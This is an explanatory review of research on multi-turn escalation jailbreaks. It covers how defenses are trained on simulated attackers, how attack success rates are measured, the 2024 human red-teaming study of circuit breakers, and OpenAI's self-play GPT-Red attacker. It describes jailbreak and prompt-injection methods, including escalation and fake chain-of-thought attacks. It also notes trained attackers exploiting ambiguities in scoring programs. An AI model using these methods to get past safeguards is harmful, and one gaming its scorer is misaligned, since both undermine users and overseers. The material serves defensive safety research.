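# Whether defenses trained on simulated escalation attacks hold against human multi-turn attackers

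## How models are trained against simulated escalation, and how the result is tested

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn from huge collections of text that include material on weapons, fraud and other crimes. Developers therefore add safety training, which teaches a model to refuse requests for harmful help. A jailbreak is a way to get around that training. Many jailbreaks fit into a single message, but a multi-turn jailbreak uses several. An escalation attack is a multi-turn jailbreak that starts with harmless requests and gradually moves toward a harmful one.

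Suppose, as a harmless example of escalation, that a publisher's chatbot must not give away the ending of a detective novel. It refuses when a reader asks for the murderer's name. Another reader asks who the suspects are, then which of them had an alibi, then whose alibi the inspector came to doubt, and finally why that person had kept quiet about the will. The last answer gives away the ending, although none of the questions looked forbidden on its own.

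To prepare models for such users, developers mostly use a simulated attacker, a language model that plays the malicious user and produces conversations for training or testing. He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Turns Matter*, trained one and found that its successful conversations typically opened with safe messages and grew more harmful later. The failed ones tended to reveal their purpose too early or stayed harmless to the end.

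*MUSE* (Yan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) formalizes the exchange. The attacker has a harmful question q. At turn t it writes a message x_t based on q and the conversation so far, c_(t−1). The defending model replies with y_t, based on c_(t−1) and x_t, and the pair is added to the conversation, so c_t = c_(t−1) ∪ {(x_t, y_t)}. The researchers then put q itself to the model in the context of c_t and score the answer for harm. The loop ends when an answer is unsafe enough or the turns run out. The attacker tries to maximize the expected score, and the defender is trained to minimize it.

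Until that check, the defender has to infer q from the conversation, while the attacker knows it from the start. *SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues* (2025) also assumes that the attacker can see the prompts and replies but not the defenses inside the model, as is true of a person typing into a chat window. In the formal account, replacing the simulated attacker with a person changes only the source of the messages x_t. But training minimizes harm over the messages the simulated attacker produces, which doesn't guarantee low harm on messages from a person.

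### The training recipe

Researchers start with a list of harmful goals, usually drawn from existing collections. *MTSA* (2025) used 2,400 goals. Researchers also have to keep training goals separate from test goals, because a model might otherwise pass by recognizing the topic. *TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) took 300 goals from two public benchmarks, used 180 for training and validation, and held out 120 for the final evaluation.

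A simulated attacker then pursues each goal against a target model. In the most complete version, it adapts each message to the target's last reply. *X-Teaming* (Rahman, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) divides this work among several components: one drafts plans, one writes the messages, one scores every reply from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and one rewrites a message when the score drops.

Some simulated attackers respond less closely to their targets. In *LLMs know their vulnerabilities*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2024) had a model write the whole series of messages in advance, guessing at the target's replies, with the option of revising the messages once the real replies came in. The attack succeeded on an average of 72.7% of goals across five models without revision, and 81.2% with it. Most of its success therefore didn't depend on seeing the target's replies, which makes the method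 convenient for producing data in bulk, but much of such data contains little real reaction to a defender. *Red Queen* (Jiang, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) went further and used fixed scripts, so the user's next message is the same whatever the tested model does.

After an attack succeeds, the developers replace the harmful reply with a safe one, and where they put the safe reply determines what the model learns. Ren and colleagues used a judge model to find where harm first appeared and inserted a refusal there. Yan and colleagues also rewrote mid-conversation replies, harmful or not, at turns from which their simulated attacks had often gone on to succeed. Miah and colleagues split each conversation into one training example per user turn and had a model label each example. They substituted a refusal only where the label called for one, so the innocent opening questions of an attack kept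 their ordinary answers.

The training data also includes harmless conversations. A model trained only on attacks and refusals could learn to refuse nearly everything, and over-refusal, or refusing harmless requests, makes a chatbot less useful. Ren and colleagues used two parts ordinary conversation to one part safety data. Miah and colleagues combined 4,000 adversarial conversations with 2,400 ordinary ones and 600 that touched on sensitive subjects for legitimate reasons. Those 600 are the hardest to get right because on the surface they resemble the early turns of an attack.

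The last step is fine-tuning, a further round of training that adjusts an existing model. Three methods are in use.

In supervised fine-tuning, the model is given a conversation and the reply the developers want, and training makes that reply more probable, one word fragment at a time. Ren et al. and Rahman et al. both used this method. It gives the model examples of good replies but no direct comparison with bad ones.

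Preference optimization trains a model on pairs of replies to the same conversation c, one safe (y⁺) and one harmful (y⁻). Jiang and colleagues used a version called direct preference optimization, and Yan and colleagues built on it. It raises the probability of the safe reply relative to the harmful one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model. The loss on each pair is −log σ(β·log[π(y⁺|c)/π₀(y⁺|c)] − β·log[π(y⁻|c)/π₀(y⁻|c)]), where π is the model in training, π₀ is the frozen copy, σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the loss favors the safe reply.

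In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, a scorer rates them, and training makes the better-rated ones more likely. Miah and colleagues added this stage after supervised fine-tuning. The model made eight attempts at each example, and the reward for each attempt depended on how it compared with the average of its group. Their scoring penalized both harmful help and refusals of harmless requests.

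Each method produces a hardened model, meaning a model that has had safety training on conversations produced by simulated attackers. The choice of method affects how efficiently the model learns from those conversations but doesn't widen the range of users they represent.

### Three public training sets

Three datasets from this literature are public: SafeMTData from Ren and colleagues, XGuard-Train from Rahman and colleagues, and the Red Queen preference pairs from Jiang and colleagues.

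| Set | Harmful goals | Size | Who plays the user | Model under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeMTData | 600, from an earlier safety-training set | 1,680 conversations | WizardLM-2-8x22B | DeepSeek's chat model |
| XGuard-Train | 10,000, in 13 risk categories | 30,695 conversations | Qwen-2.5-32B | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek V3 |
| Red Queen pairs | Harmful actions in 14 categories | 11,200 pairs of replies | 40 scripted scenarios, written with Llama 3.1-70B | Llama 3.1-70B |

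Ren and colleagues give the size of SafeMTData as 1,680 in their main text and results, but their appendix describes collecting 1,000 successful attack conversations. At either size, the dataset is small, and a single attack method produced all of it.

XGuard-Train is large because it covers many topics and includes several conversations for each goal. The planning model generated two to five plans for each of the 10,000 goals, and the resulting conversations average about five exchanges. Rahman and colleagues fine-tuned their own models on a subset of 14,000 conversations, not the full 30,000.

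The Red Queen figure of 11,200 comes from 20 successful attacks for each combination of 40 scenarios and 14 categories. Llama 3.1-70B wrote the harmful reply in each pair, and Llama 3.1-405B wrote the safe one. All 40 scenarios use the same type of tactic, hiding intent behind a claim to be protecting someone, so the set covers many subjects but very few strategies. The attacks are also only loosely escalation, because the deception is in the story from the start and the later turns mostly add detail.

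In all three sets, a language model wrote the user's messages from instructions that researchers designed. Otherwise, people's role was mainly checking.

### What the numbers measure

The usual measure is the attack success rate, which is the share of either harmful goals or attempts for which the attack obtained harmful help. Jiang and colleagues counted attempts, scoring each scripted conversation as a success or a failure. Ren and colleagues counted goals and allowed three conversations for each. Rahman and colleagues also counted goals, with ten plans for each in their standard setting. An attack that gets ten tries at a goal will score higher than the same attack with one try, even against the same defense.

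Some studies instead report the safe rate, which is the share of attacks that the model answered safely, according to a judge. If the judge has only two verdicts and each attempt is counted separately, the safe rate is 100% minus the attack success rate.

The measured success rate of an attack can depend heavily on the judge, the person or model that decides whether a reply counts as harmful. Ren and colleagues had several judges score the same attacks on Llama-3-8B. The success rate was 80% by human majority vote, 74% by GPT-4o, 58% by the safety classifier Llama Guard 2, and 100% by OpenAI's moderation tool. Jiang and colleagues compared six automated judges with human labels on 100 replies and found agreement between 33% and 96%. The weaker judges often labeled harmful plans safe because the model had attached a warning to them. The best judge used instructions written for this attack,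 and its agreement fell to 87% on 300 replies from another source.

Papers also differ in the score they count as a successful attack. Ren and colleagues required 5 out of 5, while Yan and colleagues used a ten-point scale with a cut-off at 5. Ren and colleagues reported that their attack succeeded on 84.5% of goals against GPT-4o on HarmBench, a standard list of harmful requests. Yan and colleagues ran the same attack, under its earlier name ActorAttack, on the same benchmark against a model also called GPT-4o and reported 19.5%. Scoring may account for part of that gap, and the number of attempts or the version of the model may account for more of it. Comparing attack success rates across papers is close to worthless unless the judge, the threshold and the number of attempts match. A hardened model needs to be compared with the same model without the defense training, under identical conditions.

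The budget deserves a calculation, because a real attacker can simply try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

A 98% safe rate may not be enough against a determined user. If a model resists 98% of attempts (p = 0.02) and an attacker makes k = 50 of them, the chance that all fifty fail is 0.98^50, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 64%.

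The formula relies on a strong assumption, that attempts are independent. If an attack always works on two goals in a hundred and never on the other 98, its average success rate is 2%, but fifty attempts at each goal would still achieve only those two. When the odds vary between goals like this, the formula overstates how many goals repeated attempts will achieve. It can also understate the number, because a person who learns from the first ten refusals what the model reacts to has better odds on the eleventh attempt.

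Rahman and colleagues measured how their attack's success rate changed with the number of plans tried per goal. Against a Llama model fine-tuned on SafeMTData, the attack succeeded on 70.7% of goals with ten plans each and 97.6% with forty, and ten further plans added nothing. If every plan had the same independent chance of success, the ten-plan result would imply about 99% at forty, so the formula comes fairly close here. However, the test set was small. The percentages fit a list of 41 goals, so one goal more or less would shift the result by over two percentage points.

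### Four tests of a hardened model

The least demanding test uses the same attacker as training, but on held-out material. Jiang and colleagues ran it on 5,539 conversations absent from the training pairs. Those pairs covered all forty scenarios, so every test conversation used a script the model had already seen, though the combination of script and harmful action was new. The attack success rate shows whether training worked on these scripts, but not whether the model notices where a conversation is heading or has only memorized the scripts.

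Testing a model against simulated attackers that were not used in training makes memorization less useful. Miah and colleagues tested their model against seven automated attacks, five of which had contributed training data. Yan and colleagues trained on conversations from their own attack and tested against that attack and two methods from other groups. Good results on unfamiliar attackers are evidence that a defense generalizes beyond the attackers used in training, but the evidence is weaker when the two sets of attackers are similar. Simulated attackers often run on a few related language models, and their designers read one another's papers. Rahman and colleagues write that earlier automated methods lack the strategic diversity of human red-teamers, who are authorized to attack a model to find its weaknesses.

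A recorded human attack is a conversation that a person wrote against one model and that researchers replay unchanged against another. The Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks study of 2024 collected such conversations. Replaying them tests a model against people's own wording and strategy, is easy to repeat, and gives every model the same input. However, the person can't adapt to the new model's replies. If the new model refuses at the second message, the third may refer to an answer that never came. If the researchers keep the old model's replies in the transcript, the new model answers only the end of a conversation it did not take part in. A recording that still works is therefore strong evidence of a weakness, but one that fails shows only that the model stopped that exact conversation, which the person might have rescued by changing one sentence. The three training sets' own papers measured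 multi-turn resistance with automated attacks only, and Ren and colleagues call human red-teaming "orthogonal to our work".

The most demanding test uses adaptive human attacks, in which a person sees the tested model's replies and revises the attempt. It comes closest to the misuse that developers worry about and avoids the replay problem. It is also slow, expensive and hard to repeat, because the result depends on who the attackers are, how long they have, how many attempts they make and how much they are paid for a success. A successful attack proves that the model has a weakness. If every attempt fails, the model has withstood that amount of effort, but a more skilled or more patient group might still get through. To find out whether the training helped, researchers also need comparable people to attack the same model without it. That comparison is difficult on a commercial product, where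 separate filters may block a message before the model's own training has any effect.

The four tests can be ranked by how closely they resemble a human attacker, but the closer ones are not always harder. A simulated attacker that has forty plans and sees each reply as it arrives may well break a model that withstands every recorded attack.

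## The view that people defeat defenses that automated tests pass

A defense can pass an automated test by blocking the kinds of messages that its attack programs produce. But a person who meets a refusal can guess what triggered it and try an approach that nobody has programmed. On this view, a low attack success rate in an automated test shows that a model resists the test's attack programs, but gives little reason to expect that it will resist people.

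Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, defend the view by comparing two older fields. In computer security, people find most of the best attacks, using programs as tools. Programs alone do well only at simple searches such as guessing passwords. In image recognition, efficient algorithms are far more reliable than any person at finding inputs that fool a model. Nasr and colleagues argue that researchers kept the image-recognition habit of relying on automated attacks when they turned to language models, even though such attacks are slow and need a lot of computation there, and skilled people routinely do better.

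For multi-turn jailbreaks, the debate began with an experiment that the company Scale AI published in August 2024. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) tested the same defenses against experienced red-teamers and six attack programs. The models were small and are now two years old, so the success rates don't describe current products. The comparison between people and programs is still useful because few studies have tested both on the same defended models.

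### How the 2024 experiment worked

The attackers' 240 harmful goals, which Li and colleagues call "behaviors", came from HarmBench and covered subjects such as disinformation, cybercrime and harassment, but not copyright. The attackers used an ordinary chat window. They couldn't see the model's internals, edit its earlier replies or write the opening words of its next one. They could choose among three temperature settings, which control how random the replies are.

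Each goal went first to one red-teamer, who had at most 30 minutes and rated the result as a failure, a partial success or a full success. After a partial success, a second red-teamer tried the same goal without seeing the first attempt. A reviewer then compared each claimed success with HarmBench's criteria for a harmful answer. If the reviewer rejected it, a third red-teamer tried from scratch and another reviewer judged the new attempt. An attack that a reviewer approved counted only if GPT-4o agreed.

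Up to three people could therefore work on a goal, for up to 90 minutes in total. However, as Li and colleagues describe the procedure, a goal got no second try if the first person failed outright. Most of the red-teamers had already tested at least three leading language models before those models were released. The group changed during the project, but at least six people worked on each defense.

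All four defenses started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. Two come from *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024). Its method, representation rerouting (RR), works on the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it reads and writes. On texts that contain harmful answers, the loss max(0, cos(r₀, r)) penalizes similarity between the activations r of the model in training and the activations r₀ of a frozen copy. The cosine is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, so the loss pushes the model away from its old way of producing such answers. A second loss, ‖r₀ − r‖, keeps the activations on harmless text close to those of the frozen copy. After training, a model that starts on a harmful answer tends to lapse into nonsense or a refusal.

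CYGNET, a model from Gray Swan AI, combines this technique with other controls that the company hasn't fully disclosed. Latent adversarial training (LAT) disturbs the model's activations during training so that it learns to behave safely even when its internal state favors a harmful answer. DERTA extends refusal training so that the model learns to break off a harmful answer it has already begun.

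The six attack programs each had a single turn to succeed against the three open defenses, RR, LAT and DERTA. Four programs used only the model's output, as a user would, and two also used its internals. Li and colleagues reported results for each program and for the ensemble, which counts as achieving a goal if any of the six programs did. They call the ensemble figure "Pass@6" on their project page.

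### What people and programs achieved

The table gives attack success rates as shares of the 240 goals.

| Defense | People | Best single program | Any of six programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 5.4% | 8.3% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 35.0% | 68.3% |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | not run | not run |

Li and colleagues ran no automated attacks on CYGNET. They presented their human result alongside the 0% that Zou and colleagues had reported for several automated attacks on the same HarmBench goals. Li and colleagues warn against comparing the two numbers directly, because the two teams may have used different system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation).

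People also did better against machine unlearning, which is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. On 43 biosecurity questions, their success rate was 25.6 percentage points higher than that of the six programs combined, although they had no 30-minute limit in this test.

Successful human attacks took between 12.6 and 17.3 minutes on average across the four defenses. This time was a poor guide to how well a defense resisted attack. RR resisted people best, but successful attacks on it averaged 13.9 minutes, compared with 17.3 for LAT, which people broke far more often.

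Li and colleagues summarize their results as more than 70% success against defenses that had reported single-digit rates. Later papers have repeated the figure, including *M2S* (2025), which cites it as evidence that human multi-turn jailbreaks get past even the best defenses. But the summary is less precise than the table of results, in which people stayed well below 70% against RR and each of the six programs succeeded against DERTA on at least 16% of goals.

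A developer who ran the six programs would have known that DERTA was weak, so it hardly counts as a defense that passed an automated test. The real examples are RR and LAT, which held against the whole ensemble on at least nine goals in ten, but which people then broke on half and three quarters of the goals, respectively.

### What the experiment did not test

Li and colleagues chose attack-agnostic defenses, which are not trained against any particular attack method. They excluded models trained against a specific attack because such a model could score well just by having learned that attack, and its score would then be a poor guide to how it handles anything else. This made the comparison cleaner, but it also means the experiment has no data on whether training with simulated escalation protects a model from human attackers.

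Nasr and colleagues discuss circuit breakers under the heading of training against existing attacks, but that label is disputable. The data that Zou and colleagues used for Llama-3 consisted largely of harmful replies with the users' requests removed, which is very different from escalating conversations. Zou and colleagues also claimed robustness only for single-turn conversations, so the red-teamers broke RR in a setting that the claim didn't cover.

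The automated attacks were limited too, since all six were single-turn. Li and colleagues knew of Crescendo, an automated escalation attack that builds on the model's own answers, but left it out because its code wasn't yet public. About 92% of the successful human attacks on HarmBench goals took more than one turn, so the study doesn't show how much of the gap came from using human attackers and how much from using multiple turns.

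Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) later supplied part of the missing comparison in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, by running an automated version of Crescendo against RR. They made 20 attempts at each of ten goals, and each attempt could last up to ten turns and backtrack up to ten times. A language model scored 54.2% of the attempts as successful, slightly less than against the original Llama model. Zou and colleagues had reported an average of 3.8% for RR across their single-turn tests.

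The 54.2% is close to the 51.7% that people achieved, but one is a share of attempts and the other a share of goals. Ten goals is also a very small sample, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the scoring model's judgments didn't always match their own standard of success. Even so, an automated attacker often got past RR once it could hold a conversation. For this defense, much of the gap in the 2024 study probably came from the use of multiple turns.

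Bullwinkel and colleagues also looked at why RR failed. They trained a classifier on single-turn examples to tell harmful from harmless text by the model's activations, then applied it to the final, harmful reply of five Crescendo conversations. When they included more of the preceding conversation, the classifier usually labeled less of the same reply as harmful. RR reacts to activations that resemble those of its harmful training examples, so it doesn't react to a harmful reply whose activations resemble those of harmless text. Pasting the whole conversation into one user message gave nearly the same result, which suggests that the accumulated context matters more than its division into turns.

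Splitting a prompt across turns still matters sometimes. *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024) compared prompts with identical content in one turn and in several, and found that the outcome could differ in either direction. A defense that holds against one format may therefore fail against the other.

Other researchers have sometimes credited the 2024 study by Li and colleagues with results it doesn't contain. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite it as evidence that Crescendo works against circuit breakers, although Li and colleagues never ran Crescendo. Citing it as proof that people defeat models hardened on simulated escalation overstates its results even more. The study supports that conclusion only by analogy, as a case in which resistance to one set of attackers didn't carry over to another.

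### The objection from retries, time and test design

Critics of comparisons like this one object that the results may reflect how the researchers set up the tests. A person who can send messages for half an hour, restart at will and change the temperature gets many chances at each goal. These critics argue that a program might succeed as often if it got as many chances.

Li and colleagues raise much of this themselves. They limited people by time and programs by computation, and there is no obvious way to convert one into the other. They didn't count or penalize the messages people sent, and the red-teamers varied in skill. People had several turns and a choice of temperatures, whereas some programs had access to the model's internals. Human attacks also cost orders of magnitude more, so a comparison at equal cost might come out differently. They caution against reading the results as a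 one-to-one comparison or as a declaration that human red-teaming is superior.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, state the objection in general terms. An attack success rate estimates an underlying probability, and two rates are comparable only if they estimate comparable probabilities. It would be misleading to judge a new drug by comparing its two-year survival rate with the old drug's three-year rate. They argue that jailbreak researchers often do something similar when they compare the best of many attempts with a single attempt.

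Their main example is a published comparison of two automated attacks, the first of which succeeded 89% of the time and the second 31%. For each goal, the first attack drew 392 replies from the model and kept the most promising, while the second drew only one. If each reply independently has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful reply in 392 is 98%. The first attack's higher success rate could therefore be due entirely to the number of replies it drew.

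Chouldechova and colleagues tested how much repetition alone can achieve by sending 160 plain requests, with no jailbreak, to a Llama 2 model 50 times each at a very high temperature. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. An earlier study of 17 jailbreak methods had reported 88% for the best method on the same model, and 31% for plain requests tried once. The two studies' judges weren't identical, and Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many of the requests weren't really harmful, so the 83% doesn't measure danger. But a method allowed 50 tries has to beat a high baseline before its success can be credited to more than repetition.

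A lenient judge can make retries look more productive than they are. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), repeating unchanged requests appeared to succeed every time when the check looked only for refusal phrases. The success rate was 50% when a language model evaluated the answers and about 42% in an informal manual review. *MT-JailBench* (2026) points out that a multi-turn attack may have a higher success rate because of better messages, better decisions about when to retry or change direction, or a larger search budget. Published comparisons of whole attack methods usually don't separate these three causes.

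All this makes the gap between people and programs hard to interpret, but it doesn't establish that retries caused it. It is even hard to say who had the larger budget. People had more money and more freedom to change course, but GCG, one of the six programs in the 2024 study, very probably made more queries. Nasr and colleagues describe a typical GCG run as 500 steps with 512 queries to the model at each step, or about 256,000 queries for one goal, far more than anyone could type in half an hour.

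The 2024 results offer a rough check. If the programs fell short only because they made too few attempts, using all six should have raised the success rate well above that of the best one. Against DERTA, the rate rose from 35.0% to 68.3% of goals, so further automated attempts might well have closed much of the remaining gap of about 20 points. The other five programs added only 2.9 points against RR and 4.2 against LAT. Six related single-turn methods aren't the same as many fresh starts with one good method, so this check can't rule out retries as the explanation, but it makes them less convincing for RR and LAT than for DERTA.

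Results on CYGNET also support this view. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) reports that an automated attack succeeded on 5% of goals, making up to 6,000 attempts per goal with small random changes to the text. People had succeeded on 70.4%, with at most three red-teamers per goal. When the researchers changed CYGNET's system prompt, the automated attack's success rate rose to 67% according to the text and 86% according to a figure caption, but users of a chat product normally can't make that change.

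People, by contrast, can adjust each retry to the last refusal. This freedom confounds any test of whether people are inherently better attackers than programs. A developer deciding whether to release a model has less reason to discount it, because malicious users have the same freedom. Li and colleagues note that such users usually want answers to a few harmful questions, not 240, and can spend far longer than 30 minutes on each or bring in more people. The human success rates are therefore more likely to understate the risk of release than to overstate it.

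### How far the replies go

Defenders of the 2024 comparison can point to three features of it that worked against the people or that retries don't easily explain.

GCG and AutoPrompt could use the model's weights and activations, yet neither program succeeded on more than 3% of goals against RR or LAT. The human attackers saw only a chat window, so privileged access can't explain their success. The two programs might have scored higher if Li and colleagues had adapted them to each defense instead of running them at default settings.

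Later work shows how much adapting an attack can matter. Zou and colleagues had tested RR with an attack that directly manipulates the numbers into which a model converts its input text, and reported success rates of 9.6% on Llama and 15.7% on a second model, Mistral. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (2024) raised the rate to 100% on both with three simple changes to that attack. The paper describes this access as unrealistic for models that companies keep closed, and Li and colleagues had excluded such attacks for a similar reason. However, Nasr and colleagues also reached 100% on HarmBench against circuit breakers with an attack program that trained itself on feedback about its attempts and wrote its attacks as ordinary text. The argument about access is therefore a sound reply to the charge that people had an unfair advantage, but it doesn't show that a well-adapted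 program couldn't have done as well.

A second point in the study's favor is that the human pipeline ended with a GPT-4o filter, which removed between 5.7% and 11.6% of the human successes that reviewers had already approved, depending on the defense. Without the filter, the human success rate would have been roughly 58% instead of 51.7% against RR, and roughly 85% instead of 75.4% against LAT.

GPT-4o also judged the automated attacks, but there it judged first, and people then reviewed every reply it marked as harmful. Li and colleagues checked 100 of the replies it marked as harmless and found no harmful ones. Even if about 3% of such replies were harmful, a sample of 100 could contain none. If GPT-4o had missed successes on 3% of goals for each of the six programs, and always on different goals, the ensemble's success rate would rise by 18 points. The gap between human and automated attacks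 would then be about 25 points for RR and 47 for LAT, but would nearly disappear for DERTA.

A judge can distort a comparison between two systems even if it is equally accurate on both. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks truly succeed half the time on each system, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. It can still report success rates of 46% and 60% if it tends to miss successful attacks on the first system and count failed attacks as successes on the second. The 2024 study limited this problem by using human review for both human and automated attacks, and the remaining asymmetry seems to have favored the automated ones. Scoring is therefore unlikely to explain the large gaps. The filter does not account for any extra time or turns people may have had.

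The objection doesn't as easily explain why CYGNET did better than RR against automated attacks but worse against people. In the tests by Zou and colleagues, the average attack success rate was 0.8% against CYGNET and 3.8% against RR. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* also found CYGNET much harder to break. Human attackers, however, succeeded on 70.4% of goals against CYGNET and 51.7% against RR. Li and colleagues take this as a warning that automated success rates aren't a reliable substitute for human ones.

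People can reverse the ranking of two defenses without any special skill, just by making more attempts than the programs did. Whether this happens depends on how the chance of failure is spread across goals. Suppose one defense fails every time on 4% of goals and never on the rest, while another fails 1% of the time on every goal. The second looks stronger after a single attempt at each goal. After 50 attempts, the first has still failed on only 4% of goals, while the second has failed on about 40%. Chouldechova and colleagues observed a milder version of this with Llama 2, where settings with similar single-attempt rates gave very different results after 49 attempts.

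The comparison between CYGNET and RR also has practical weaknesses. The two automated averages come from Zou and colleagues and the human rates from Li and colleagues, and the two groups may have used different system prompts. The red-teamers weren't always the same people. CYGNET also ran through an interface that let a conversation continue after the circuit breaker had stopped a reply. To keep this from inflating the main figure of 70.4%, Li and colleagues counted only successes that came before any such stop. Including later successes would have raised the figure to 77.5%.

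RR and LAT allow a cleaner comparison, since Li and colleagues tested each against both people and programs. The ensemble of automated attacks succeeded on 8.3% of goals against RR and 10.0% against LAT, while people succeeded on 51.7% and 75.4%. A developer comparing only the automated scores would have seen little difference between the two defenses, although the gap against people was almost 24 points. The automated results did put the three open defenses in the same order as the human results, so there is stronger evidence that automated tests mismeasure the differences between defenses than that they get the order wrong.

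### Later contests between people and programs

Nasr and colleagues made a more even comparison in 2025 by testing human attackers and an automated search on the same 29 scenarios, each pairing a model with a defense. The human attackers were over 500 participants in an online competition. The task was prompt injection, which means using text to make a model break instructions of higher authority. The participants planted the text in material that a model would read while doing a job for someone else. At least one participant succeeded in every scenario, and the search succeeded in 69% of them.

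The participants broke all 29 scenarios as a group. Nasr and colleagues counted a scenario as broken if any participant broke it, and up to several hundred people tried each one, while the automated search had one run of at most 800 queries. Of the three participants who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in about 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. Nasr and colleagues also believe the search would have improved considerably with several independent runs. The group's perfect score therefore owes much to its size. That score is still relevant to a company with a public product, which also faces many malicious users, but the contest involved planted text and no conversation, so it is only indirect evidence about multi-turn jailbreaks.

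*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) found that automated attacks succeeded more often than manual ones in records from Crucible, a set of AI security challenges that users could attempt by any means. Users who automated at least part of their work succeeded in 69.5% of cases, compared with 47.6% for those who worked by hand. Those who relied on automation alone succeeded in 76.9%. Only 3% to 5% of users automated anything, and because they chose to do so themselves, they may have been more skilled than the rest. A person also decided to automate each of these attacks and picked the challenge to attack. The result counts against the idea that people do best unaided, but it is compatible with the claim that a person who can choose the tool and the target will find weaknesses that a fixed set of programs misses.

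## The view that strong automated attackers can stand in for people

The simulated attackers behind the public training sets were ordinary language models following instructions researchers wrote in advance. They didn't get better as the defending models improved. Some researchers therefore think people get past hardened models because the training attacks were weak, fixed and few. On this view, a much stronger attacker that trains alongside the defender would produce protection that also holds against people.

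In July 2026, OpenAI published the most ambitious attempt to act on this view. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe an automated attacker trained with about as much computation as the company's recent models receive in their own reinforcement learning stage. They argue that existing collections of attacks are too small, whether they come from human red-teamers, language models told to attack, or real attacks on products. A model trained on such a collection, they argue, soon overfits to its patterns and stays vulnerable to anyone who adapts. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), adds that human red-teaming is too slow to supply the volume and variety of attacks that training needs.

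The reasoning can be put as an inequality. Let H(a, D) be the harm that attack a elicits from defender D. A person's attack h is one of the possible attacks, so H(h, D) ≤ max_a H(a, D). If training pushed the right-hand side close to zero, no person could do much harm. But training only lowers H(â, D), where â is the best attack that the automated attacker finds. How well the protection carries over to people depends on how close that search comes to the true maximum, or at least on whether it covers the attacks people would think of.

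### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

Wallace and colleagues used self-play, a form of reinforcement learning in which models improve by competing with each other. The attacker started as a copy of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time. Most of the training was on prompt injection.

Each round begins with an ordinary task for the defender, such as searching the web or fixing a program. The training system picks a place where an outsider could plausibly have put text, such as an email body, and gives the attacker a harmful goal, such as making the defender leak private data. The attacker usually receives the user's latest message and the original content of the place it may edit.

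The attacker then drafts an attack and can test it on the defender before submitting. A tool inserts the draft, runs the defender and returns the result, often with the probability the defender gave to each word fragment and feedback from a judge. The attacker revises the draft or writes code that tests many variants until it chooses to stop or runs out of time, and only the final version counts.

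Wallace and colleagues measured the value of these trial runs separately, using an attacker without special training. With the same number of queries, the attacker succeeded more often when it could revise after each result than when its attempts were independent, and the advantage grew with the number of queries. The red-teamers in the 2024 experiment by Li and colleagues could also learn from a refusal.

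Programs and language models check whether each submitted attack is valid. An attack gets no reward if it changes something an outsider couldn't control or breaks a limit on format or length. Without this check, the attacker could be rewarded for impossible attacks, and the defender would learn to resist threats that no real person could pose. The jailbreak tasks have two more filters. One rejects messages that already contain the forbidden content and only ask the model to rework it, since the answer would give the user nothing new. The other rejects conversations that don't resemble those of a plausible user.

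The checks are imperfect. In tasks where the defender had to obey fixed rules, trained attackers often exploited ambiguities, for example by making a harmless request whose answer the scoring program wrongly counted as a violation. These false successes do little to help a defender resist real attackers.

In the last step, the defender carries out its task with the submitted attack in place, and both sides receive a score. In the tasks with planted text, the attacker earns a reward if its attack is valid and achieves the harmful goal. The defender has to ignore the planted instruction and finish the user's task, so it can't score well by stopping work whenever something looks suspicious. In the jailbreak tasks, a rubric measures how close the defender's reply comes to a maximally harmful answer. Training pushes the attacker to raise that score and the defender to lower it.

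In smaller test runs, the attacker's success rate fell whenever the defender learned to resist a tactic and recovered when the attacker found another. Early on, the attacker made crude attempts to override the defender's instructions, and later it produced "fake chain-of-thought" attacks, in which the planted text imitates the defender's reasoning.

These smaller runs also include the closest thing to a controlled test of the view. Wallace and colleagues trained defenders against three kinds of attacker: a fixed language model, the same kind of model with access to trial runs, and an attacker that learned through self-play. The self-play attacker produced the fastest improvement and the most robust defender. However, the score was an average over direct prompt injection tests, most of which used attacks from OpenAI's own trained attackers. The result is therefore good evidence that training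 against stronger simulated attackers gives better protection against simulated attacks, but much weaker evidence that it gives better protection against human attackers.

### Why one defender narrowed the attacks

In preliminary runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of strategies, a failure known as mode collapse. Reinforcement learning rewards the hundredth success with an old tactic as much as the first success with a new one. Training the defender at the same time evidently wasn't enough to prevent this, though it should help, because a tactic stops earning reward once the defender resists it.

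Suppose defender A falls only for false claims of authority and defender B only for invented emergencies. An attacker that always faces A can succeed every time by claiming authority. If it faces A and B equally often without knowing which one it is facing, either tactic alone succeeds half the time. It can do better only by first finding out which defender that is.

Wallace and colleagues therefore trained GPT-Red against many defenders, including models that resist different types of attack. To see whether this worked, they trained an attacker against nine frozen models and tried the attacks it found for each model on the other eight. The attacks didn't always transfer, which suggests the attacker had learned to look for each model's specific weaknesses.

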